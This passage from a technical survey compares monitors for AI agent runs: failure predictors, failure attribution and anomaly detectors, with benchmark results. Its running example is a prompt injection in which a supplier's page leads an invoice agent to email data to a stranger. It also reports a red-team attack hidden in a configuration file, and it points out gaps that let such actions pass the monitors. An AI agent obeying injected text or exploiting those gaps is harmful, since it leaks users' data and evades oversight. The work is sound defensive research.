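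| AgentClinic | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.785 | 0.849 | 0.792 | 0.865 |
| AgentClinic | GPT-5-mini | 0.763 | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.781 |

Even plain pooling does well outside AgentClinic, which suggests that failing agents usually behave differently over many steps. Precog-RM has the highest score in seven of the nine rows, but several of its leads are smaller than the variation between repeated tests.

Precog-RM clearly loses on BFCLv3 with GPT-5-mini. Gill and colleagues point out that the order of steps matters there and that Precog-RM doesn't account for it. But order can't be the whole explanation, because the pooled vectors don't capture it either and still reach 0.927.

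Precog-RM's advantage is larger when there are few labelled runs. With one labelled success and one labelled failure per task, it scored 0.871 on Tau2-Bench, compared with 0.751 for the best alternative. With eight of each, the scores were 0.926 and 0.874. A company that introduces a new task could therefore get useful predictions after labelling only a few runs.

### Which parts of a run matter

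Actions alone or observations alone were nearly as informative as both together. With pooled vectors, the better of the two scored within 0.014 AUROC of the combination in every row, and the worse one within 0.05. This makes sense if an observation mostly reflects the action before it. For example, a refund confirmation implies that the agent asked for a refund. Prompt injection breaks this pattern, because a hidden instruction on a supplier's page can't be inferred from the agent's action of opening the page.

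In the one case that Gill and colleagues could test, the agent's written reasoning added nothing to pooled actions and observations. The reasoning still predicted the outcome fairly well by itself, with an AUROC of 0.886, but including it in the clustering lowered the score from 0.916 to 0.852.

Giving Precog-RM the position of each step lowered its AUROC from 0.906 to 0.814. Shuffling the steps afterwards barely changed the lower score (0.811), so the model hadn't learned to use their order. Position numbers may be a poor way to describe runs of different lengths, since step 12 can be the middle of one run and the end of another. Order may still matter, since pairs of states improved predictions for GPT-5-mini on BFCLv3.

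Removing the transformer lowered the score to 0.803. Replacing the plain average in Precog-RM with a weighted one made little difference (0.901). Evidence that an agent will fail its task seems to be spread over many steps, whereas a weighted average would be more useful for detecting a single injected email. Each of these tests of Precog-RM's design used only one training run, so small differences mean little.

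### New models and new kinds of work

Precog-RM works fairly well on runs by a model whose runs it wasn't trained on. Its average AUROC was 0.795 when it was trained on runs from only one other model and 0.835 when it was trained on runs from two, which is close to the AUROC of about 0.86 it reaches on familiar models. So a company that changes its agent's model may not have to retrain the encoder immediately, although it still needs labelled runs for each task.

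A new kind of work is a much bigger problem. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models. "Random weights" is an untrained version of Precog-RM.

| Training data | Tau2-Bench | BFCLv3 | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | 0.923 | 0.879 | 0.793 |
| The other two benchmarks | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.623 |
| All three benchmarks | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
| None (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

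Training the encoder on the wrong kind of work was worse than no training, apparently because an encoder trained to recognise failed refunds discards differences that matter in a diagnosis. But one encoder can serve several areas if its training covers them all, so a company could train one on pooled labelled runs from its invoice, sales and support agents.

### Why AgentClinic is difficult

A medical agent may reach the right diagnosis from what its model already knows, whatever the patient says. To measure this, Gill and colleagues repeated each case without letting the agent order tests. They found no confirmed drop in the success rate in 62% to 83% of the cases, depending on the model, and left those cases out of the evaluation. They also left out the last step of every run, because it states the diagnosis.

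The remaining cases were hard to predict, partly because the result isn't settled when the interview ends. The researchers had the same model give its final diagnosis ten times from each finished interview. In 17% to 34% of the runs, the answers were a real mixture of right and wrong, so even a perfect reading of the interview would give an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95.

That limit explains only part of the low scores, because for GPT-5-mini it is 0.89, while Precog-RM reached 0.78. A newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra, was almost fully consistent, with a limit of 0.99, so this source of uncertainty may shrink as models improve.

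### Stopping runs early

A monitor often has to judge a run before it ends. Gill and colleagues trained a version of Precog-RM on partial runs and let it stop a run once it predicted success or failure with a probability above 0.9. It stopped 45% of runs early on Tau2-Bench, and 84% of those predictions were correct. On BFCLv3, it stopped 37% of runs, with 90% of predictions correct. A well-calibrated model would be right more than 90% of the time at this threshold, so Precog-RM's probabilities were too high on Tau2-Bench.

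The researchers then used these predictions to save computation in training. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an agent attempts the same task several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. Generating the attempts took 89% of the computation in their setup. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on Tau2-Bench's retail tasks, with 16 attempts per task. When Precog-RM was confident in its prediction, it cut the attempt short and supplied the predicted outcome as the reward.

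With a threshold of 0.8 and labelled examples collected in advance, training needed 47.3% less computation. The trained model solved 31.9% of the test tasks, compared with 35.0% after ordinary training and 20.8% before training. It therefore kept $(31.9-20.8)/(35.0-20.8) = 78\%$ of the improvement from ordinary training. Each figure for the trained models is an average of three training runs, whose results varied by about 3.6 points, so the real gap between the two methods could be larger or close to zero.

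The saving doesn't account for collecting the examples, 16 per task from a larger model, which took at most 1,184 runs for the 74 training tasks, compared with 16,000 attempts in ordinary training. A threshold of 0.7 saved 63.0% but kept only 53% of the improvement. A more cautious setting, which let four of every 16 attempts finish and used only examples from the current training, saved 10.1% with no measurable loss.

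### The earliest decisive error

An engineer who can predict that a run will fail still has to find the cause in order to fix it. Suppose an agent has to report the total of July's invoices. At step 3 it opens the June folder, at steps 4 to 8 it reads and adds those invoices correctly, and at step 9 it reports the wrong total. The mistake becomes visible at step 9, but step 3 caused it. Step 3 looks normal on its own because the agent often opens folders.

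Researchers call the search for such steps failure attribution. The usual definition relies on an imagined replay. We keep everything before step $t$, replace the action at step $t$ with a correct one and let the agent continue. If the new run, $\tilde{\tau}_t$, succeeds, step $t$ is a decisive error. The root cause is the earliest one:

$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tilde{\tau}_t) = 1\}$$

where $Z$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the example, correcting either step 3 or step 9 would produce the right total, so the root cause is step 3.

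The definition is clear but hard to apply. Someone has to know the correct action and be able to restore the files, websites and databases to their earlier state. The agent's choices are partly random, so the new run may succeed or fail by luck. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that several errors often combine. If the agent opens the wrong folder and also misreads the currency, correcting either mistake alone still gives a wrong total, so neither counts as a root cause under the definition. The paper instead counts every error that contributed to the failure and that the agent didn't later correct.

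*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also questions whether most failures have a single cause, and recommends combining several opinions about each failure. A short list of steps likely to have caused the failure may be more useful to an engineer than one answer.

### Who&When and two earlier methods

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the standard test. Who&When contains failed runs by teams of agents, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. In 126 runs, software assembled a new team for each task. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a fixed team designed by people. In 2025, the best of three methods based on language models identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%.

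Newer models do better. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct answer to each task and had it check the run one step at a time. It found the labelled step in 32% of the runs by assembled teams and 19% of those by the fixed team.

Some methods use less compute because they don't have a language model write out an analysis. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) encodes the text of each step and the agent's name with a small text encoder. A bidirectional LSTM then processes the vectors forwards and backwards, and an attention layer compares every step with every other. The final score includes a small bonus for early steps, because early mistakes tend to cause later ones. Without that bonus, accuracy fell by almost 3 points on both sets.

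StepFinder's published accuracy is 29.6% for assembled teams and 23.0% for the fixed team, but Jin and colleagues got 22.9% and 19.0% when they retrained it. The original study used different settings for the two sets and trained StepFinder on failed runs that a language model had written for similar tasks, while Jin and colleagues used one configuration and their own training data. The original study compared StepFinder with GPT-4o, and its advantage over language models has since shrunk or disappeared.

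MASPrism, introduced by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), needs no training. A small language model reads the run, and MASPrism flags the steps the model predicted least well. It treats these steps as symptoms and looks for their source using the model's attention weights, which show how strongly the model drew on earlier text. In Jin and colleagues' tests, this worked for 33.9% of the runs by assembled teams but only 5.2% of those by the fixed team, about as often as guessing.

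### How text embeddings and hidden states represent faulty steps

Before building their own method, ReCast, Jin and colleagues measured whether faulty steps stand out in existing representations. They compared text embeddings with hidden states from the last layer of their reading model, Qwen3.5-27B. For each faulty step, they calculated its average cosine similarity to the other steps of its run. They also calculated a silhouette score over all runs:

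$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ is a step's average distance from steps in its own class (faulty or not faulty), and $b$ is its average distance from steps in the other class. A score near 1 means the classes are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

| Representation | Similarity within run, assembled teams | Similarity within run, fixed team | Silhouette, assembled teams | Silhouette, fixed team |
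|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Hidden state, average over tokens | 0.84 | 0.77 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Hidden state, last token | 0.79 | 0.68 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| After ReCast's training | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

Neither text embeddings nor hidden states separate the faulty steps well. Text embeddings do slightly better in most comparisons, although the hidden states come from a far larger model that has read everything up to that step.

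The similarities within a run are difficult to interpret because the table doesn't include the similarity between two ordinary steps. The low silhouette scores are unsurprising, since a faulty search for a restaurant and a faulty search for a legal rule concern different subjects, and an encoder that groups texts by subject will place them far apart. A hidden state could still contain clear evidence of an error in a few of its 5,120 numbers, even if the others largely determine its distance from other states.

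### ReCast

ReCast looks for that evidence by transforming the reading model's hidden states and leaving the model itself unchanged. It first chooses which of the 64 layers to use. For each failed training run, the software subtracts the average vector of the other steps from the vector of the faulty step. It then gives coordinate $j$ a weight proportional to

$$\frac{\mu_j}{v_j+\eta}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average difference in that coordinate, $v_j$ is its variance over the runs, and $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by values near zero. A coordinate gets a large weight if faulty steps differ from the others by a large and consistent amount. For example, if two coordinates have an average difference of 0.4 and variances of 0.1 and 0.8, their weights are about 4 and 0.5. The software tests these weights on runs it held back, divides the layers into eight blocks and keeps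 the most accurate layer in each.

The rest of the method has three stages:

1. The software makes two versions of each step's vector. One rescales each layer to preserve its internal pattern, and the other subtracts the average step from successful runs to show how the step deviates from them.
2. A fixed random projection compresses each version to 2,048 numbers, and the software joins the two.
3. A transformer reads the whole run in both directions and gives each step a vector of 128 numbers, from which a final layer calculates a score. The step with the highest score is the predicted cause.

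Training combines the contrastive loss for faulty steps with a second one for steps that come just before the error or look most like it. A third loss raises the score of the labelled step relative to the run's other steps. Using only this third loss lowered accuracy on Who&When from 41.6% to 37.7%. Replacing the transformer with a network that processes each step separately lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, perhaps because the hidden states already contain much of the context.

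The training data for Who&When, ReCast-2K, consists of 1,044 successful and 1,496 failed runs. Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each label the faulty step in the failed runs, without replaying them. All three labels matched for 766 runs, two matched for 346, and people reviewed the remaining 384. The labels therefore differed for almost half of the failures, which supports the doubts about a single root cause.

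### ReCast's results

The main measure is Hit@1, the percentage of failed runs in which the top-ranked step is the labelled one. The comparison also includes CHIEF, in which a language model builds a graph of causes, and ASCon, a trained network that connects steps with the agents that took them. All figures come from Jin and colleagues, who didn't test CHIEF on the last two collections.

| Method | Who&When, assembled teams | Who&When, fixed team | AFTraj-2K | Who&When Pro |
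|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0 | 19.0 | 54.4 | 63.6 |
| CHIEF | 39.8 | 24.1 | | |
| MASPrism | 33.9 | 5.2 | 22.1 | 10.9 |
| StepFinder | 22.9 | 19.0 | 73.8 | 69.8 |
| ASCon | 26.3 | 21.8 | 83.0 | 82.7 |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 | 84.1 | 91.4 |

ReCast beats the next-best method on Who&When by 5.65 points for assembled teams and 9.19 for the fixed team. The test sets contain only 124 and 58 usable runs, so these leads amount to about seven and five runs. ReCast-2K also comes from the same two systems and the same collections of tasks as Who&When, so it may include some of the same tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence of how ReCast would perform on agents that are built differently or do other work.

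The much higher scores in the last two columns don't mean that attribution is nearly solved. Who&When Pro's developers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run if it then failed. This gives reliable labels, but ReCast trained on thousands of errors inserted in the same way, and the runs in Who&When Pro average only 5.9 steps. AFTraj-2K, from *AgentForesight* by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, mixes inserted and natural errors, and ReCast leads ASCon there by only 1 point.

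On a fourth benchmark, TraceElephant, ReCast found 35.7% and 27.0% of the causes for the same two kinds of team. Chen, Wang and colleagues built the benchmark, described in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, because earlier ones recorded only what agents wrote, not the inputs developers need for debugging.

ReCast's top three steps include the labelled cause in 72% of the Who&When runs by assembled teams and 46% of those by the fixed team. The first figure is high partly because the assembled teams' runs are short, so three random steps would include the cause almost half the time.

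In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, which shows ReCast at its best, an agent had to find the lowest house sale price in a Seattle neighbourhood, but the sales file was missing. At step 3 the agent planned an analysis with an assumed file name, and at step 7 it made up sales data. ReCast gave step 3 a raised score and step 7 the highest score.

ReCast scores a run in less than 10 milliseconds, while the language models take 3 to 30 seconds, but ReCast's figure excludes the time its 27-billion-parameter model needs to process the run. A smaller model may be enough. With a 0.8-billion-parameter model, ReCast scored 38.2% and 30.5% on Who&When, and it did better on part of TraceElephant than with the 27-billion-parameter model. ReCast needs the complete run because its transformer processes it in both directions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' system checks each step as it happens, using only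 what came before.

### Failed tasks and unsafe behaviour

Both studies define failure by the task's result. By that standard the invoice run succeeded, because the clerk received a correct summary. Precog-RM would count it as a success and learn to classify similar runs as normal. An agent that noticed the injected instruction and refused to continue might count as a failure.

Failure attribution starts from failed tasks, so it would never examine the invoice run. Similarly, *MASIF* (2026) notes that a method that looks only for the causes of final failures will miss ordinary mistakes that agents recover from.

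We could redefine failure as sending data to a stranger, but the earliest decisive error might then be opening the supplier's page. The agent would never have sent the email if it had skipped that page, but opening the page was reasonable. Jin and colleagues also consider only the agent's own actions as possible causes, so ReCast could never identify the page's text as the cause. Finding that text requires comparing the action with the sources the agent had read.

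Precog-RM could in principle learn from runs labelled safe or unsafe, but it would need at least one unsafe run of each task, and most companies have few or none. They could create some by planting instructions in test copies of the web pages their agents read. But an encoder trained on these runs might recognise only attacks of that kind, just as Precog-RM failed to transfer from customer service to medicine. Neither study tested this.

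## Detecting unusual steps and runs

Few companies have labelled examples of attacks on their own agents, but many have thousands of past runs. An anomaly detector treats those runs as a baseline and looks for departures from it. It can check whether a step resembles past steps, whether a run fits its task, and whether the steps come in a familiar order.

These checks can disagree. In the invoice run, the email to a stranger doesn't fit a request for a summary, and it is unlike past steps if the agent has only written to colleagues. But the order looks normal if the agent often sends an email after reading a document. If an agent deletes a customer's old records and then tries to back them up, both steps are ordinary and fit its task, but doing them in that order loses the records.

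### Distance from past steps

The simplest anomaly score for a step is its average distance from the most similar past steps, its nearest neighbours:

$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, x_{(i)})$$

Here $x$ is the new step's vector, $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th closest vector in the baseline, and $d$ is a distance such as 1 minus the cosine similarity. Suppose the email's three closest past steps have similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. With $k = 3$, the email's score is $(0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5)/3 = 0.4$. If the agent instead opens another invoice, and the three closest past steps have similarities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the score is 0.03.

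When $k$ is small, a single missed attack can sharply lower the score of a similar one. If an earlier email to the same thief went unnoticed and has a similarity of 0.99 to the new one, the score falls from 0.3 to 0.01 with $k = 1$, but only from 0.4 to 0.24 with $k = 3$. A larger $k$ gives more protection, but it also raises the scores of legitimate steps that the agent takes only a few times a year.

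Mahalanobis distance summarises the whole baseline by its average and its spread. *LLM as Detector* (2026), which applies it to rows of ordinary data tables, gives the formula

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the normal examples and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The formula measures distance in standard deviations. Suppose past steps have a standard deviation of 0.2 along one coordinate and 0.05 along another, and the two are uncorrelated. A step that lies 0.2 from the average along the first coordinate has a Mahalanobis distance of 1. A step that lies 0.2 away along the other has a distance of 4, because past steps hardly ever vary in that direction.

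The method needs a lot of data. For vectors of 3,072 numbers, $\Sigma$ has about 4.7 million different entries, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ doesn't exist unless the baseline contains more than 3,072 steps. When data is limited, a monitor can first compress the vectors to, say, 50 dimensions, or add a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$.

A single average also suits agents poorly, because their steps form separate groups such as file reads, web searches and emails. If half the past steps lie at −1 on some coordinate and half at +1, a new step at 0 is exactly average and gets the lowest possible anomaly score, even though the agent has never done anything like it. Nearest-neighbour scoring avoids this problem, as does dividing the baseline into clusters and judging each step within its own cluster. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses clusters this way on the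 internal activations of language models. It clusters safe examples, selects a small set of coordinates for each cluster, and scores a new example on those coordinates alone. It doesn't test agent runs, but the same idea could apply to them.

### Isolation forests, one-class SVMs and autoencoders

Three other standard detectors work on any set of vectors:

- An isolation forest repeatedly picks a random coordinate and cuts the data at a random value. A point that ends up alone after only a few cuts, averaged over many random trees, is unusual.
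- A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around most of the baseline and scores a new point by its position relative to that boundary.
- An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each vector and then rebuilds it. It learns to rebuild normal examples, so a large error suggests an unusual one. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each example into a small region of possible values instead of a single point.

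None of these methods needs examples of bad behaviour, but without them, none can learn which differences matter. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this limitation. Teams of agents worked through simulated escape rooms built from small problems with known answers, so software could label every action as right or wrong. The study tested 25 detectors on 17,180 actions, of which about 20% were wrong.

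| What the detector learned from | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Gemma 4, a language model that reads the trace | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | DOMINANT, which models the trace as a graph | 0.70 |
| Labels for 5% of the anomalies | DeepSAD and G-Safeguard | 0.80 |
| Labels for all training actions | XGBoost, a set of decision trees | 0.88 |

Apart from the language models, the detectors without labels found almost no useful signal. This isn't surprising, since mistakes can be too common to be outliers. Averaged over five underlying models, for example, the agents failed 41% of the time at the action that applies a puzzle's solution. Mistakes in choosing the next puzzle were the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51. A bad choice reads just like a good one and is wrong only because of the dependencies between puzzles.

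A few labelled anomalies help considerably, and scoring can still take very little compute. *TripletAD* (2026) introduces a detector for rare anomalies and scarce labels, and tests it on Who&When Pro, the collection of runs with one inserted error. It trains a separate detector for each type of agent, treating the inserted error as the anomaly and the steps before it as normal. It leaves out later steps because the error may have affected them. Once a step is embedded, scoring it takes 0.17 milliseconds on one processor thread.

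### Choosing the baseline

The same step can be normal or unusual depending on what the monitor compares it with. Suppose the company also has a sales agent that writes to new contacts every day. The email to the stranger might score 0.05 when compared with the steps of all the company's agents, because it resembles thousands of sales emails, but 0.4 when compared with only the invoice agent's own steps.

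A baseline of runs of the same task shows most clearly what is unusual, but a monthly task produces only 12 runs a year. A baseline for one agent has more data and still reveals behaviour that is new for that agent. A baseline for all agents is useful mainly for new agents and for detecting actions that no agent in the company should take. The escape-room results also support keeping a separate baseline for each model, because the AUROC of one Gemma detector varied by nearly 0.38 depending on which model had produced the runs.

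A sensible compromise is to use the narrowest baseline that contains enough runs and to convert each score into a percentile. Unlike a raw score of 0.4, "stranger than 99.5% of this agent's past steps" means roughly the same thing for every agent.

Large baselines slow down nearest-neighbour searches. *LLM as Detector* reduces its baseline by clustering the normal examples and keeping only the real example nearest to each cluster's centre. For an agent, this could reduce a million steps to a few thousand, but it might drop rare legitimate steps and cause false alarms when similar steps occur later.

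Whatever baseline it uses, a detector of unusual behaviour can miss behaviour designed to look ordinary, and the behaviour it flags may be harmless.

### Trajectory Guard

Trajectory Guard, a detector that Advani published in January 2026, came out of two failed attempts. It checks both whether a run fits its task and whether its steps form a plausible sequence.

Advani first averaged the vectors of each run's steps and applied a VAE, an isolation forest and a one-class SVM to the averages. The VAE did best, with an F1 score of 0.69. Advani then fine-tuned a small encoder to place each task close to the run that carried it out. This raised F1 to about 0.82, but the encoder ignored the order of the steps, and training on one format of run made it worse on another.

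In the final design, a small network turns the task's embedding, a vector of 384 numbers, into a vector $v_t$ of 128. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, processes the steps in order and condenses them into another vector of 128 numbers, $v_s$. A second GRU then produces a reconstruction of the original sequence of step vectors from $v_s$ alone.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

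$$\mathcal{L} = \max\bigl(0,\; d(v_t, v_s) - d(v_t, v_s^{-}) + 1\bigr) + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

Here $v_s^{-}$ is the vector of a run from a different task, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}$ is the average squared error of the rebuilt sequence. The first term is zero when the wrong run is at least 1 further from the task than the right one. For example, if the right run is at distance 0.4, the wrong one is at 1.1 and the reconstruction error is 0.2, the loss is $(0.4 - 1.1 + 1) + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.4$.

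On the validation data, using the contrastive and reconstruction terms together gave an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the contrastive term alone and 0.75 for the reconstruction term alone.

Advani trained Trajectory Guard on 5,752 good runs from two public collections. One describes steps in plain language, such as "Check roaming charges", and the other lists tool calls. To create anomalies for testing, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three unsuitable steps into good runs. In one customer-service run for a telecom company, GPT-5 added a search for new apps to download. The main test set had 1,000 good runs and 836 altered ones.

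| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest on averaged vectors | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| One-class SVM on averaged vectors | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| VAE on averaged vectors | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Phi-3-mini as judge | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 as judge | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
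| Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The isolation forest and the SVM scored lower than a detector that flagged every run, which would score about 0.63 on this set. Trajectory Guard nearly matched the best judge. It took 32 milliseconds per run with a graphics processor and 161 without one, which is still less than a third of the fastest judge's 557.

The F1 of 0.92 may overstate how well the method would work on other runs. GPT-5 also wrote the anomalies that Advani used to set the alarm threshold, so the threshold suits that kind of anomaly. The altered runs in the published examples are two steps longer than the originals, and reconstruction errors grow with length even for good runs, so the extra length may account for part of the score. F1 also falls from 0.96 for runs of 2 to 5 steps to 0.87 for runs of more than 10, and many agents take 100 steps or more. The drop is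 probably because the GRU compresses every run into 128 numbers.

The detector flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failures from Who&When. Neither external collection contains normal runs, so these figures don't measure false alarms. The detector was not trained on data from either source, and it might have flagged harmless runs from them just as often.

The training runs contain actions but not the text that tools returned. Trajectory Guard could detect that the email doesn't fit a request for a summary, but it couldn't connect the email to the supplier's page.

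### Why averaged vectors fail here

Averaged vectors predicted success well in Gill and colleagues' experiments. Advani attributes the averaged vectors' failure here to dilution by the ordinary steps, but that effect should be mild in such short runs. If four similar steps gain two odd ones, whose vectors are perpendicular to the others and to each other, the new average's similarity to the original falls to $4/\sqrt{18} = 0.94$, which is a substantial shift.

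The difference in setting probably matters more. Gill and colleagues trained their classifiers on labelled runs of the same task, so the classifiers could learn which direction in the space separated success from failure and ignore the rest. Advani's detectors had no labelled failures, and their baseline mixed banking, telecoms, music and many other subjects. Two good runs about different subjects can easily be further apart than a good run and its altered copy, so a distance-based alarm mostly picks up differences in subject. Failed runs also tend to differ from successful ones in many steps, while GPT-5 changed at most three.

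A company that wants to use averages should therefore keep a separate baseline for each task and label some failures. To catch a single strange step, it should score the steps individually.

### Order and conditions in TraceAegis

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) checks the order of steps explicitly. It needs only the tool calls and responses that pass through a company's gateway, not the agent's instructions or reasoning. It uses a language model instead of embeddings.

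One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It always looks up a list of symptoms (A1), asks for recommended departments (A2), and then fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs orthopaedics (B) and psychiatry (M), which the agent may visit in either order. TraceAegis builds its baseline from past runs as follows:

1. It assigns each tool to a level. A1 is on level 1 and A2 on level 2, while B and M share level 3 because past runs contain them in both orders.
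2. It splits each run into short units that pass through the levels once. A1→A2→B→M becomes A1→A2→B and A1→A2→M.
3. A language model extracts a rule from each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics".
4. It merges the rules of units with the same tools, so the condition for orthopaedics grows to include knee pain, arm pain and so on.

TraceAegis splits a new run in the same way. If it finds a unit that never occurred before, it raises an alarm about the order of steps. Otherwise, a language model compares the run's conditions with those in the rules. This should catch an agent sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

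The researchers generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for this agent and the same numbers for an agent that handles purchase requests. Half of the abnormal runs contain an unfamiliar sequence, and half have a familiar sequence with the wrong content. The table compares five language models with and without TraceAegis.

| Model | Clinic, F1 alone | Clinic, F1 with TraceAegis | Purchasing, F1 alone | Purchasing, F1 with TraceAegis |
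|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Splitting the runs matters most. Without splitting, the F1 for the clinic fell from 0.97 to 0.76 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.95 to 0.50 with GPT-OSS-120B, because the rules mixed several departments. Without the conditions, the F1 scores fell to 0.91 and 0.89. In the purchasing test, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model. Of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content, it caught from 64 with Gemma to 130 with the two best models.

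In a further test at a technology company, a red team (staff acting as attackers) manipulated an agent that searches software for security flaws. In one attack, the team hid instructions in a configuration file that made the agent write its report before testing its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such changes to the sequence. Liu and colleagues call this an accuracy of 94.3%, but it is recall, and they don't report how many normal runs TraceAegis flagged.

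All three agents follow a nearly fixed workflow, so an unfamiliar order of steps is strong evidence of trouble. It would be weaker evidence for an agent that researches suppliers on the web, which would produce new sequences every day. The invoice agent falls between these cases. If it has ever read a page and then emailed the bookkeeper, the order check would pass the email to the stranger, and only the recipient check could catch it. The recipient check is lenient because the language model is instructed to accept extra items as long as at least one matches, so an email to both the bookkeeper and the stranger might pass.

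Yeh and colleagues detect unusual sequences of steps without explicit rules. Their model learns from successful runs how an agent's hidden states normally change from one step to the next, then flags the steps of a failed run that depart from this pattern. This method should tolerate more variety than TraceAegis, but it requires access to the hidden states of the agent's own model.

### TrajAD and other models that write a verdict

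Another option is to train a language model to read the run and identify errors. *TrajAD* trains Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to output "normal" or "anomaly" and the number of the first faulty step. The agent can then return to the step before the error and try again. This works for a calculation or a draft, but it can't undo an action such as sending an email.

Its training data, TrajBench, starts from 34,436 good runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated household tasks. A language model inserted an error at a chosen step and continued the run as though the agent had made it. The errors include mistakes that ruin the task, detours that waste effort, and continued work on a task that is impossible or already finished. This process produced 31,742 faulty runs, each paired with its original. People checked 500 of them and agreed with the type of error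 in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

| Model | F1 for detection | Faulty step found and described |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 30.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD (Qwen3-4B after training) | 81.8% | 53.8% |

In the last column, a model gets credit only if it names the right step and its description of the error resembles the true one. The researchers added the description requirement because models often guessed the right step without recognising the error.

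*TrajAD* shows that training can make a small model much better at locating errors. It also concludes that general-purpose language models can't locate errors regardless of their size, but its experiment doesn't support such a broad claim because the largest model tested has 8 billion parameters. Some of the trained model's ability carries over to new kinds of work. When the researchers left household tasks out of the training, F1 on those tasks barely changed (83.1%, compared with 83.8% when they were included), but the share of errors that the model located and described fell from 52.5% to 38.3%.

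*OpenClawBench* (2026) trains a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on 9,809 runs to label each new run as normal or as having one of five problems, such as an error that the agent ignored. On a test set of 2,646 runs, this detector did better than GPT-5.4, a stronger model, whichever model drove the agents. GPT-5.4 was given no labelled examples, so part of the detector's advantage may come from having learned the benchmark's labelling criteria.

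These detectors are more informative than a distance because they identify the step and the type of error, but they are as vulnerable to injected text as any other language-model judge.

### Warnings before a run ends

A detector that waits for the complete run would report the stolen invoices after the thief has them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, estimate after each step how likely the run is to turn out unsafe:

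$$q_t = P(y = 1 \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

Here $y$ is 1 for an unsafe run, and $x_t$ describes step $t$. A separate language model with 4 or 8 billion parameters reads the run, and the system takes that model's hidden states at each of the agent's actions. It compares these states with eight patterns it learned from other runs. One pattern corresponds to an agent that keeps working after its tools return irrelevant pages, and 97% of the steps that best matched this pattern came from unsafe runs. A GRU then combines the steps so far and the changes between consecutive steps into $q_t$.

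The training data only has one label per run, so nobody has to mark the moment when a run became dangerous. For safe runs, training pushes $q_t$ down at every step. For unsafe runs, it pushes $q_t$ up with a weight that grows as the run proceeds:

$$w_t = \left[\frac{t/T-\rho}{1-\rho}\right]_+^{\gamma}$$

$T$ is the number of steps, $\rho$ sets when the weight starts to rise, $\gamma$ sets how steeply it rises, and the plus sign means negative values count as 0. With $\rho = 0.2$, $\gamma = 1$ and ten steps, the weight is 0 at step 2, 0.5 at step 6 and 1 at step 10. This lets the system stay undecided early in a run that later goes wrong.

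On ATBench, a set of 1,000 runs of which about half are unsafe, TRACES had an average AUROC of 0.82 with the smaller reading model and 0.78 with the larger, across measurements taken after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each run. The best earlier system averaged 0.63. TRACES raised an alarm before the last step in 48% of the unsafe runs with the smaller model and 41% with the larger.

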